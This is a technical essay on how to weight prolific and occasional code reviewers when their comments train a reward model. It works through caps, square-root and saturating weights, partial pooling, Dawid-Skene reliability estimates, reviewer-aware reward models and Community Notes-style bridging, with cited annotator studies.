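The simplest remedy is a cap on any one reviewer's influence share, say 25%. To bring A down to 25%, the trainer has to count A's 500 comments as if there were only 167, because lowering A's count also lowers the total, in this case to 667. Counting them as 250 would leave A with 33% of a total of 750. With A at 167, B's 200 comments make up 30% of the total, up from 20%, so the trainer has to apply the cap again, this time to both reviewers.

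If $k$ reviewers are at the cap $c$ and everyone else's comments add up to $R$, each capped reviewer counts as

$$x = \frac{cR}{1 - kc}$$

comments. With A and B both capped, $R$ is 300 and $x$ is 0.25 × 300 / 0.5 = 150. The total is now 600, C has 17% and each of the others 1.7%, so nobody else is over the limit and the process stops. Each of A's comments gets a weight of 0.3 and each of B's 0.75. The effective number of reviewers is 6.3.

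A cap on each reviewer's share of the influence can't be lower than one divided by the number of reviewers. With three reviewers, at least one must have a third or more, so a 25% cap is impossible.

The trainer could keep 150 of A's comments and discard the other 350 instead of using fractional weights. That makes sense if someone can pick out the best 150. Choosing at random would lose text for no benefit, and might remove the only comments on a rare kind of bug.

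Weights can also lose information if A writes about things that nobody else covers. Privacy research has the same problem, because methods that hide whether any one person is in a data set often limit how much each person can contribute. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) shows that such a limit biases the result, and that the bias depends on how much people's contributions differ. A low limit does little harm if everyone contributes much the same thing, but A's comments differ from everyone else's, since A wrote 450 of the 500 comments about storage.

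A cap for the whole project can also leave A with most of the influence on what the model learns about one module. With a weight of 0.3, A's 450 storage comments still count as 135, against 50 from the five other reviewers there, so A has 73% of the influence. Applying the 25% cap to storage separately would count A's comments as 17, but the whole module would then count as 67 comments instead of 500, and the model would learn little about storage from anyone. Weighting can't supply the in-depth reviews that the other five didn't write, so if the trainer scaled the module back up to 500, each of their 50 comments would count 7.5 times, and the model might overfit to them.

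### Square roots and equal weights

A cap only reduces the weight of reviewers above the limit. Square-root weighting is more gradual. It makes each reviewer's influence proportional to the square root of their number of comments, so a reviewer with four times as many comments as a colleague counts twice as much. The square roots are 22.4 for A, 14.1 for B, 10 for C and 3.2 for each of the others, which gives A 20%, B 13% and C 9%. The twenty occasional reviewers together have 58%, almost three times their original share.

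Giving every reviewer equal weight goes further. Each of the 23 reviewers gets 4.3% of the influence, the effective number of reviewers rises to its maximum of 23, and the occasional reviewers together have 87% of the influence. Each of their comments counts 50 times as much as one of A's.

Both schemes are sensitive to how many people comment only once or twice. If another 77 people each leave one comment, equal weighting gives them 77% of the influence. A trainer can limit this by requiring a minimum number of comments, but any minimum is arbitrary. The square root is also an arbitrary choice, a convenient compromise between counting comments and counting people.

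### A weight that levels off

Statistics offers a way to derive the compromise. Suppose that every comment is a noisy measurement of something reviewers are trying to judge, such as how serious a kind of flaw is. Comment $i$ by reviewer $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the right answer, $b_j$ is the reviewer's personal leaning, which is the same in all their comments, and $e_{ij}$ is variation from one comment to the next. Call the variance of the leanings between reviewers $\tau^2$ and the variance within one reviewer's comments $\sigma^2$. The average of $n_j$ comments by one person then has the variance

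$$v_j = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j}$$

More comments shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. However many comments A writes, the average still includes A's leaning.

To estimate $\mu$, the trainer combines the reviewers' averages using weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. The variance of the result is $\sum_j w_j^2 v_j$, which is smallest when $w_j v_j$ is the same for every reviewer. If it weren't, moving a little weight from a reviewer with a high value to one with a low value would reduce the total. The best weights are therefore

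$$w_j \propto \frac{1}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}$$

This is the reviewer's total weight, so the trainer divides it by $n_j$ to get the weight of each comment. The formula gives every comment equal weight when the leanings don't vary, and every reviewer equal weight when only the leanings vary.

The balance between the two depends on the within-reviewer correlation, $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. With the total variance set to 1, the reviewer's weight becomes

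$$\frac{n_j}{1 + (n_j - 1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, the factor by which the number of answers from one source overstates the information in them. If $\rho$ is 0.1, A's design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so A's 500 comments carry as much information as 9.8 comments from different people. B's 200 are worth 9.6, C's 100 are worth 9.2, and an occasional reviewer's 10 are worth 5.3. No reviewer's comments can be worth more than $1/\rho$, which is 10 here.

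The table compares all the schemes. The last column shows how many comments, each from a different person, would estimate $\mu$ as well as each scheme does if $\rho$ is 0.1.

| Scheme | A | B | C | Twenty others | Effective number of reviewers | Worth in independent comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership weights | 61% | 18% | 8% | 13% | 2.4 | 24 |
| Equal weight per comment | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 3.3 | 32 |
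| 25% cap | 25% | 25% | 17% | 33% | 6.3 | 59 |
| Square root | 20% | 13% | 9% | 58% | 12.0 | 100 |
| Equal weight per reviewer | 4% | 4% | 4% | 87% | 23.0 | 129 |
| Saturating weight | 7% | 7% | 7% | 79% | 21.7 | 134 |

The saturating weight yields the most information, as it must under the assumptions used to derive it. The cap yields less, but still almost twice as much as equal weight per comment.

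The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. If it were 0.01, A's comments would be worth 83 independent ones and A would keep 22% of the influence. Measuring the correlation would require several reviewers' independent opinions on the same changes, which ordinary review records seldom contain. The correlation also depends on the subject. Ines always asks for early returns, so her hundredth request adds nothing to her first. Whether a particular line has a race condition depends mostly on the code, so her comments about races are much closer to independent. A single correlation would be too low for comments like those about early returns and too high for comments like those about races.

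Reward-model theory arrives at the same two variances. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider $m$ people who each judge $n$ pairs of answers. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between a model's average loss on these judgements and its average loss on everyone's is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

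Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one person's judgements, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much people's average losses differ. If these are 0.09 and 0.01 (a correlation of 0.1), the probability is 95%, and 23 people make 1,000 judgements between them, the limit is 0.136. Unlimited judgements from the same 23 people would only lower it to 0.131, whereas spreading the 1,000 judgements over 230 people would lower it to 0.037. For a fixed number of judgements, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person.

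The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. It also assumes that the judges are a random sample of the people the model will serve. The reviewers of one project are not a random sample of programmers, so a general model would need comments from many projects as well as many people.

### When reviewers differ in competence

The saturating weight assumes that all reviewers are equally competent. It treats each person's leaning as an equally large random departure from the right answer, with A's no more likely to be right than a newcomer's. But in the Microsoft data, about 70% of comments from people who had reviewed the file before were useful, compared with about 35% from people reviewing it for the first time. If those figures applied to the three regular reviewers and the twenty occasional ones, useful comments would make up 63% of the training weight under equal weight per comment,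 58% with the cap, 50% with square roots and 42% with the saturating weight. Limiting the regular reviewers therefore brings in a wider range of opinion but gives more weight to weaker comments.

One way to include competence is to multiply each reviewer's saturating weight by an expertise factor $q_j$:

$$w_j \propto \frac{q_j}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}$$

The factor raises the limit on a reviewer's influence, but the limit still applies however many comments the reviewer writes. If A, B and C get a factor of 2 because their comments are twice as likely to be useful, A's share rises from 7% to 12% and the twenty others together keep 65%. A never counts more than twice as much as a reviewer with a factor of 1 who writes as many comments.

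The factor should not keep rising with the number of reviews, because it would then bring back the effect of review volume that the rest of the formula removes. Review ownership would have this problem, but a count of earlier reviews capped at five would not.

Measuring competence directly is harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that preference data has no true labels to check annotators against, and that the finished model's quality is weak evidence about any one annotator. They suggest checking whether each annotator's answers are consistent with one another. In their model, a careful annotator answers according to a real preference and a careless one picks at random, which produces inconsistent answers. This check would catch a reviewer who isn't paying attention, but not Ines's early returns, because she is perfectly consistent about them.

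A trainer can still use a cap as a final safeguard, but it must come after the expertise weight. Capping A and B at 150 comments each and then multiplying by the ownership weights would bring A back up to 34%. Applying the cap last leaves both at 25%, even though A's ownership is twice B's. A cap erases any difference between the people it applies to, so it is a poor main method. With the saturating weight and a factor of 2, nobody in the example comes near 25% for the whole project, but A would still have 43% in the storage module, and the cap would bring that down to 25%.

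### What reweighting does to preference data

No published study has tested these limits on code reviews, so the nearest evidence comes from people who label or write data for language models. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three data sets of language-understanding questions in which a few workers had written most of the examples. Models could recognise the most productive workers from their writing, and often did worse on examples by people who were not in the training data. Review comments are also free text, so there is good reason to expect similar problems from a dominant reviewer. But the study did not test whether giving the productive workers less weight would have helped.

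Newer preference data sets tend not to be dominated by a few annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one in which 3,603 people held conversations with a model and compared its answers. The median person completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249. At least half completed 26 or more, so the total is above 46,000 and the most active person's share is at most about 0.5%. A's share is a hundred times larger, so even if capping prolific annotators made no difference in data like this, it could still make a difference in a project with a dominant maintainer.

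*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weight per annotator with equal weight per case, using 44 cases in which an annotator had given the same chatbot answer very different scores on different occasions. The average gap between scores was 35.0 points out of 100 when each case counted equally and 33.2 when each annotator did. The difference is small, but it was measured in a summary of a few dozen cases, not in a trained model.

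Choosing annotators by quality had a much larger effect. In a second data set, people rated how harmful various requests were. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so selecting for consistency also selected for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Weighting code reviewers by expertise could have a similar side effect, for instance if the most experienced reviewers also insisted most on a certain style. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

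Reweighting reviewers can change many labels without changing how models rank, so its effect is easy to miss. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' is an extreme form of reweighting. The two groups disagreed about a large share of individual comparisons but ranked the six models in the same order. With ten models, a disturbance of the same size would have a 0.86 probability of changing the order. The experts also disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so giving experts more weight doesn't produce a single expert opinion.

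Together, these studies show that the choice of annotators can change the labels considerably, and that models pick up the habits of prolific writers. They don't show how low a cap should be, or whether a saturating weight would work better than a simple cap. A trainer would have to test these options on the project's own data.

### Changing who reviews

Weights can only redistribute influence among existing comments. If A writes nine-tenths of the comments on storage, the lasting remedy is for other people to review storage code. If the 23 reviewers had each written the same number of the 1,000 comments, the set would have been equivalent to 190 independent comments, compared with 134 for the best weighting of the actual data.

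Hajari and colleagues simulated a different way of assigning reviews. They went through the history of their five projects in order and replaced one reviewer of each pull request with the person a recommender ranked first. The simulation then counted the substitute as knowing those files, which affected later recommendations. The table shows the average change from the actual history. Expertise is the share of files in a change that its reviewers had worked on or reviewed before, and files at risk are those that at most one active developer knows.

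| Rule for choosing the substitute | Expertise | Gini coefficient of reviews | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest review ownership | +15% | +7% | +60% |
| cHRev (recent comments on the files) | +11% | −2% | +2% |
| Knows fewest of the files | −41% | −20% | +72% |
| WhoDo (recent work and current workload) | +7% | −11% | +46% |
| SofiaWL (WhoDo plus turnover risk) | +3% | −12% | −28% |

Assigning reviews by ownership concentrated them further. In the Rust project, the top 20% of reviewers would have done 88% of the reviews instead of 84%. Weighting comments by ownership in training creates the same feedback, but assigning reviews by ownership also determines who gains experience.

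WhoDo cut the top fifth's share in Rust to 59%. But it often chose people who contributed little and soon left, so more files were at risk, with at most one person who knew them. To prevent this, SofiaWL checks whether a change includes a file that two or fewer active developers know. If so, it picks someone who doesn't know the files well but has contributed steadily over the past year. Otherwise, it uses WhoDo. SofiaWL cut the top fifth's share in Rust to 68%, a smaller drop than WhoDo's, but it also reduced the number of files at risk on average across the projects.

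The simulations assume that authors accept the suggested reviewer. Rigby and colleagues tested this at Meta in a randomized trial with 28,000 authors, half of whom saw suggestions that took workload into account. Based on past reviews, the researchers had expected the workload of the top-ranked reviewer to be 73% lower, but in the trial it was only 18% lower. Authors could choose from five names, and when the first was someone with time to spare but too little experience, they picked a name further down. The share of changes for which authors chose the first name fell from 30% to 20%.

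Rigby and colleagues conclude that their trial casts doubt on Hajari and colleagues' findings, because authors can ignore the suggestions and keep going to the usual experts. If only a quarter of the simulated change had happened in Rust, as at Meta, the top fifth's share would have fallen to about 78% instead of 59%. This estimate is rough because Meta measured time spent on reviews rather than their number and gave workload less influence on the ranking than WhoDo does. In the trial, the milder system did not detectably lengthen reviews or reduce the time reviewers spent on each change.

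Meta had more success when it assigned a person directly. In another trial, with 12,500 authors, when a change was sent to a team without naming anyone, the system picked one of the three highest-ranked reviewers at random. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers didn't rush. Rigby and colleagues didn't measure whether this spread the work more evenly, but it should, compared with always choosing the highest-ranked reviewer.

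Random assignment would also make the comments more useful as training data. When authors choose their reviewers, A may comment on locks more than B does only because authors send A the changes that involve locks. With random assignment, both see the same mix of code, so a lasting difference between their comments comes from the reviewers.

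## Separating personal taste from shared standards

Two reviewers may comment differently because one knows more, because their tastes differ, or because they work in different modules. Lowering one reviewer's weight doesn't separate these causes.

### The parts of a judgement

Suppose a trainer measures how strongly reviewers press for one kind of change, such as a lock or an early return. A simple model splits a judgement $y$ by reviewer $j$ in module $m$ into four parts:

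$$y = q + c_m + t_j + e$$

$q$ is the shared standard, $c_m$ is the module's convention, $t_j$ is the reviewer's taste, and $e$ is noise that varies between comments. Each kind of request has its own values. When Ines asks for a lock, $q$ is large and her taste hardly matters. When she asks for an early return, $q$ and $c_m$ are close to zero, and nearly all of the pressure comes from $t_j$.

A model trained on everyone's comments without their names can only learn the average judgement for each kind of code. If $s_{jm}$ is a reviewer's influence share within the module, that average is

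$$\bar{y}_m = q + c_m + \sum_j s_{jm}\, t_j$$

The noise averages out over many comments, but taste remains unless other reviewers' tastes offset it. In the audit's example, A wrote 90% of the comments in the storage module, so the model learns 90% of A's taste there. A 25% cap for the whole project only lowers that to 73%. If A had written every storage comment, the cap would leave the average unchanged, because it would scale all of them equally. A lower weight might make the model fit storage code less closely and rely more on what it learned elsewhere, but it would then learn less of A's knowledge as well as less of A's taste.

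Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, derive the same result for a different problem, in which stress changes how people label chatbot answers. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learns the average, across mental states, of the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another. More data averages out independent deviations around a stable preference but does not remove a persistent shift in one direction. Their argument is theoretical, and it applies to a reviewer's taste because taste is a persistent shift.

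Pooling also hides where people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two sets of comparisons between chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair, and they had diverging preferences on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair, and they had diverging preferences on 24%. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. A reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores barely revealed these splits. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when the judges agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on every individual judgement to predict a range of scores for each answer. These models were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and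 1 is perfect. Such a model could show a trainer that reviewers disagree about early returns, but only if the data include reviewers who disagree.

### Two reviewers and two modules

Suppose Ines is the only reviewer of a module called `core` and Ravi is the only reviewer of another called `api`. When a change contains an error path that writes nothing to the log, Ines asks for a log message 80% of the time and Ravi 20% of the time. Perhaps `core` has a convention of logging errors, or perhaps Ines likes logs. In the model's terms,

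$$0.8 - 0.2 = (c_{\text{core}} - c_{\text{api}}) + (t_{\text{Ines}} - t_{\text{Ravi}})$$

This is one equation with two unknown differences. Every row of the table fits the existing reviews perfectly.

| Explanation | Difference in convention | Difference in taste | Ravi would ask in `core` | Ines would ask in `api` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention only | 60 points | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Taste only | 0 | 60 points | 20% | 80% |
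| Half of each | 30 points | 30 points | 50% | 50% |

A few cross-reviews would help show whether the difference is taste or convention. More reviews by the same people in the same modules wouldn't help, however many there were, because the two explanations predict different results only for reviews that nobody has done. If Ravi reviews five `core` changes with unlogged errors and asks for a log message in at least three, the trainer can conclude that the difference is convention, and otherwise that it is taste. This rule is right 94% of the time.

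Smaller differences and mixed explanations require more reviews. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the same five reviews would lead to the wrong conclusion 32% of the time, and cutting the error rate to about 5% would take roughly 65 reviews. Estimating Ravi's rate in `core` to within ten percentage points could take nearly 100.

Having Ines review changes in `api` would test the model's assumption that a reviewer's taste is the same in every module. If the first cross-reviews suggest that her requests for logs reflect taste, but she asks for logs in only 20% of `api` changes, then her preference depends on the module, and one taste term per reviewer is too simple.

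Cross-reviews within a project also can't separate a shared standard from a convention that holds in every module. A rule that all the scheduler's reviewers apply everywhere becomes part of $q$, even if no other project follows it. A trainer building a general model therefore needs reviews from several projects, preferably including some by people who review in more than one.

### Where to find overlap

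The model can compare two reviewers who haven't worked on the same code if they each share code with another reviewer. For example, if Ines and Ravi both review one module, and Ravi and a third person both review another, the model can compare Ines with the third person through Ravi. Some overlap usually exists. In the audit's example, A wrote 50 comments outside storage and five other people wrote 50 comments inside it. But any one kind of request may come up only a few times in those 100 comments.

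Pull requests with two reviewers are the most obvious source of evidence about shared standards, but the second reviewer can usually read the first one's comments. If Ines has already asked for a log message, Ravi has no reason to repeat the request, and his silence could mean that he agrees, disagrees or didn't notice the problem. Reviews are better evidence when each person submitted theirs before they could see the other's. Adopting a CODEOWNERS file may make pull requests with two reviewers less common, since Lulla and colleagues found fewer reviewers per pull request afterwards.

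When one maintainer takes over a module from another, we can compare their reviews of it. If Ravi takes over `core` from Ines and requests for log messages drop from 80% to 20%, the earlier requests probably reflected Ines's taste, provided that the module's code and rules stayed much the same. If the requests continue at 80%, Ravi may be following an existing convention or may have picked up Ines's habit, but in either case the preference is no longer just one person's.

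A trainer can also commission second reviews, ideally of randomly chosen changes from modules where one person does most of the reviewing, with the original comments hidden. It is cheaper to show the second reviewer an old comment and ask whether they would have made the same request, but seeing the comment may influence their answer. Asking whether they would also make the request in an unrelated project helps to separate a project's own conventions from shared standards.

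Some of the commissioned work should show the same reviewer equivalent code more than once, to measure the noise in their judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar checks for chatbot ratings, with repeated items, different wordings and a random order. They also warn that people can be perfectly consistent yet interpret a word such as "helpful" differently from one another. Code reviewers could also disagree about what "readable" means, so the questions should name a specific change.

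A written style guide can show that a comment enforces a convention, even without a second reviewer to compare against. If the guide for `core` requires errors to be logged, Ines is enforcing a rule even if nobody else reviews there. The guide's history matters because a maintainer may have written a personal preference into it. That preference becomes a convention once other reviewers apply it, but comments from before that point may reflect taste. Many conventions are never written down, so the lack of a written rule is only weak evidence that a comment reflects taste.

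*ResponseRank* (2025) provides some evidence that repeated judgements are useful. It used agreement among MultiPref's four judges as a sign of how strong each preference was. This raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The model also matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. That figure doesn't measure a reduction in human work, because several people had to judge each pair to show whether they agreed.

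### Partial pooling

Four methods can use this overlap, though the tests described below used chatbot answers or social media notes rather than code review comments. Partial pooling is the closest to the model above. It gives each reviewer a taste term and pulls it towards the average when the reviewer has few comments, much like the earlier adjustment to review ownership in small packages. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris published an influential version in 1973.

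The trainer first fits a shared model, including the module conventions, and calculates the average gap $\bar{d}_j$ between each reviewer's judgements and the model's predictions for the same code. The spread of these gaps is partly noise. Subtracting the noise leaves an estimate of $\tau^2$, the true variance in taste. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance within one reviewer's judgements and $n_j$ for their number, the estimated taste is

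$$\hat{t}_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}\,\bar{d}_j$$

If the within-reviewer correlation is 0.1, as in the earlier example, the method keeps 10% of the gap for a reviewer with one comment, 53% for one with ten comments and 98% for one with 500. The trainer then subtracts the estimated taste and refits the shared model.

Separating a reviewer's taste from shared standards requires stable reviewer identities, several judgements from each person, and modules that share reviewers. Without that overlap, the software will still produce an answer. If only reviewer A reviews the storage module, for example, the software splits the difference between A's storage reviews and other reviews into A's taste and the module's conventions, using the variances it assigned to each. The result would look like a measurement of A's taste but would depend entirely on those assumed variances.

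Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested partial pooling on PRISM, a data set in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. A reward model scored each answer, and Raj used an offset and a slope to convert that score into a predicted rating. With the same conversion for all 1,394 raters, the typical error on ratings held back from fitting was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate conversion for each rater reduced the error to 23.7, and partial pooling reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% below the single conversion. Partial pooling made predictions worse at around three ratings per rater but beat the single conversion from five. Separate fits needed 20 ratings per rater to match the single conversion.

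Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which by themselves reduced the error by 7.5%. An offset measures how high or low someone's marks are in general. For a code reviewer, that would be strictness rather than a taste for early returns. It cancels out when the same person compares two versions, so the reward model in Raj's test picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time with or without partial pooling. On MultiPref, where people compared answers, the improvement was only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%.

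For preference pairs, a trainer therefore has to attach the taste term to a feature of the code. If $h(y)$ is 1 when a version uses an early return and 0 when it doesn't, the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) + t_j\,\big[h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big]$$

In the earlier example, Ines made half of the comparisons, and the pooled reward model scored early returns 1.10 points higher. With this term, the model can attribute most of that gap to Ines, and the shared gap moves closer to zero, the value her colleagues' comparisons imply. The trainer needs a list of style features like early returns, and could get it from automatic style checkers or by reading the most frequent requests.

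Partial pooling increased the error for 28.1% of Raj's raters. It changes estimates most for people with few ratings, so a specialist who comments rarely but has unusual, well-founded views would look more ordinary than they are.

### Estimating reliability with Dawid-Skene

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method in 1979 for combining several people's labels when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that each item has a true label and that each person makes errors at their own rates. For code review, the labels could be "needs a change" and "fine". Let $\pi_k$ be the share of changes whose true label is $k$, and let $C^{(j)}_{k\ell}$ be the probability that reviewer $j$ gives label $\ell$ when the truth is $k$. The probability that $k$ is the true label of change $i$, given the labels $y_{ij}$, is

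$$\gamma_{ik} \propto \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

The calculation can start with provisional answers from a majority vote. It compares each reviewer's labels with these answers to estimate their error rates, then uses the formula to recalculate the answers, giving more influence to reviewers with lower error rates. It repeats both steps until the figures stabilize.

The method needs several independent labels for each change. Two reviewers giving yes-or-no labels leave five unknowns (the share of changes that need work and two error rates per reviewer), but the data provide only three independent proportions. The trainer therefore needs at least three reviewers, unless some of the correct answers are already known. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to source code comments, with two language models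 as labellers and 400 human labels to set the starting error rates.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their system estimates the true preference for each pair, drops estimated ties, and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. They tested it with three training methods on two chatbots of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of a fixed older model. The win rate rose in 32 of 36 results, and 15 of those increases were statistically significant. In one typical case, it rose from 43.7% to 46.6% on a set of difficult questions. Without the reliability estimates it was 42.5%, so the estimates were necessary for this gain.

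Part of the gain may come from leaving out contested pairs. The system classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting. Simply removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about raised the same win rate to 45.2%. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a substitute, so the improvement there can't be strong evidence that the method learned which people to trust.

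The reliability scores are also a poor measure of people who have labelled few examples. In MultiPref, most annotators with very low scores had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate. A trainer who used such scores as reviewer weights would penalise people for reviewing only occasionally.

### Reward models that know the reviewer

A reward model can also take the reviewer's identity as an input and learn how each person would score a piece of code. *LoRe* (2025) does this for chatbot users with a small set of shared scoring functions $R_k$ and a personal weight $w_{jk}$ for each:

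$$r_j(x, y) = \sum_k w_{jk}\, R_k(x, y)$$

One function might come to measure correctness and another nesting. Ines would then have a high weight on both, while a colleague might have a high weight only on correctness.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) fits such a model starting from a table with a row for each person, a column for each pair and the person's choice in each cell. Matrix factorisation finds a few patterns that approximately reproduce the table, which gives each person a set of weights and each pair a set of scores. A neural network then learns to predict the scores from the text, and further training adjusts the network and the weights together. For a new person, *LoRe* keeps the shared functions fixed and learns only the weights from a handful of comparisons. Barreto and colleagues also adapt a reward model to individuals through shared features.

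When the model is in use, the trainer chooses a panel $P$ of reviewers and averages their predicted scores:

$$\bar{r}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} r_j(x, y)$$

If Ines would score an early return 3 points higher and five colleagues are indifferent, a panel that gives all six equal weight raises its score by 0.5 points, even if she wrote half of the comments. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed choosing the panel explicitly, a method they called jury learning. A tool for the scheduler could use the scheduler's current maintainers as the panel and drop Ines after she leaves, without retraining the model.

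Averaging dilutes expertise as well as taste. If only Ines recognises a race condition, her six-person panel gives the problem a sixth of the weight she would give it. Panels should therefore be chosen by subject, so that people who know concurrency judge concurrent code. The model can produce a score for Ravi on storage code even if he has never reviewed any, but that score is a guess based on his other reviews and on people who resemble him.

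Direct comparisons with simpler methods are scarce. Raj reports that P-GenRM, a model that groups users into learned types and adapts to them at the time of use, predicted PRISM ratings more accurately than partial pooling did.

### Bridging

Bridging gives credit to a comment when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, developed it for the fact-checking system on Twitter (now X) that has since become Community Notes. Users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The model predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

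$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is the user's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness to everyone. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place users and notes on a line of viewpoints, which the system learns from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side. The system published a note if $i_n$ was at least 0.40.

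For code review, the notes would be review comments and the raters would be other reviewers. Suppose nine reviewers who like early returns have a factor of 1 and one who dislikes them has a factor of −1. The nine rate Ines's request for an early return 1 and the other reviewer rates it 0, so the average rating is 0.9. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and all ten reviewers are equally lenient, the model fits these ratings exactly by giving the request a helpfulness of 0 and a factor of 0.5. If all ten rate her request for a lock 1, that request gets a helpfulness of 0.5 and a factor of 0, so it passes the threshold and the early-return request does not.

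The fitting procedure also penalises large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times that on the factors, so the model attributes as much as it can to viewpoint before crediting a note as helpful. If only the nine people on one side rate the lock request, the lowest-penalty fit to their ratings gives it a factor of 0.42 and a helpfulness of 0.08. A correct bug report would then look like a matter of taste because nobody from the other side had rated it. In a module with one reviewer, bridging would withhold credit from both good and bad comments.

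In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by an 84% majority reduced the likelihood of agreement by 22%. Code review data may be too sparse for bridging to work as well. The notes that the system analysed had an average of 18 ratings each, while many review comments get a response only from the code's author. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that a simulation in which everyone rated every note suppressed 1.3% of the helpful notes, while larger simulations with incomplete ratings consistently suppressed more than 40%.

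One line may also be too few to represent people's viewpoints. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026, *Two Fault Lines*) fitted the model to Community Notes data with different numbers of lines. A second line reduced the prediction error on new ratings by 6.0%, and a third by only 0.3%. They interpret the first line as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions. Programmers may likewise disagree about nesting and about comments for unrelated reasons, so a trainer should test more than one line.

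Bridging doesn't solve the problem of concentration either. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that 20% of raters produced 80% of the ratings, and that a small group of active, polarised raters could both block notes and help them through. Andreou and Sirivianos add that heavy raters may determine which viewpoints the model learns, so caps or saturating weights would still be useful when fitting it.

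### When the dissenter is right

A reviewer who disagrees with everyone else may have seen something the others missed. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements they classified in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Such errors can be hard to spot, and a method that treats the minority as unreliable will be wrong in some of these cases.

Suppose Ines, Ravi and a colleague named Mei independently review 100 changes. Forty have an obvious defect that all three report, and 50 are sound. The other ten have a race condition that only Ines sees. Dawid-Skene starts from the majority vote and labels those ten changes as sound.

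| | Ines | Ravi | Mei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| True reliability | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reliability according to Dawid-Skene | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reliability here is the average of the share of defective changes a reviewer reports and the share of sound changes they pass. Dawid-Skene counts Ines's ten correct reports as false alarms and ranks her last, although she is the best reviewer. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the wrong answer fits the labels perfectly, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help either. The method assumes that people make mistakes independently, but Ravi and Mei miss the same bugs for the same reason. If each had missed 20% of the 50 defects independently, they would have missed about two in common instead of ten.

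A related method, GLAD, gives each item a difficulty level and each person a single ability score. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), it suits data in which some items are harder to label, while Dawid-Skene is better at capturing each person's pattern of errors. GLAD could assign the race conditions a high difficulty, which might lower its confidence in the majority, but it uses no outside evidence that Ines is right.

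Known outcomes provide that evidence. Suppose tests and later bug reports show that Ines reports 95% of race conditions, Ravi and Mei each report 20%, and all three raise false alarms on 2% of changes without one. If 10% of changes have a race condition and only Ines flags a particular change, the same formula gives a 78% probability that she is right. The error rates must be specific to concurrency, because averages over all kinds of code would hide her advantage.

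Wojcik and colleagues also drop raters whose early ratings match the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. Ines matches 90% of the time in the example, so she would pass this filter. In a module where 40 of 100 changes had race conditions that only she could see, she would match on 60% and the filter would remove her.

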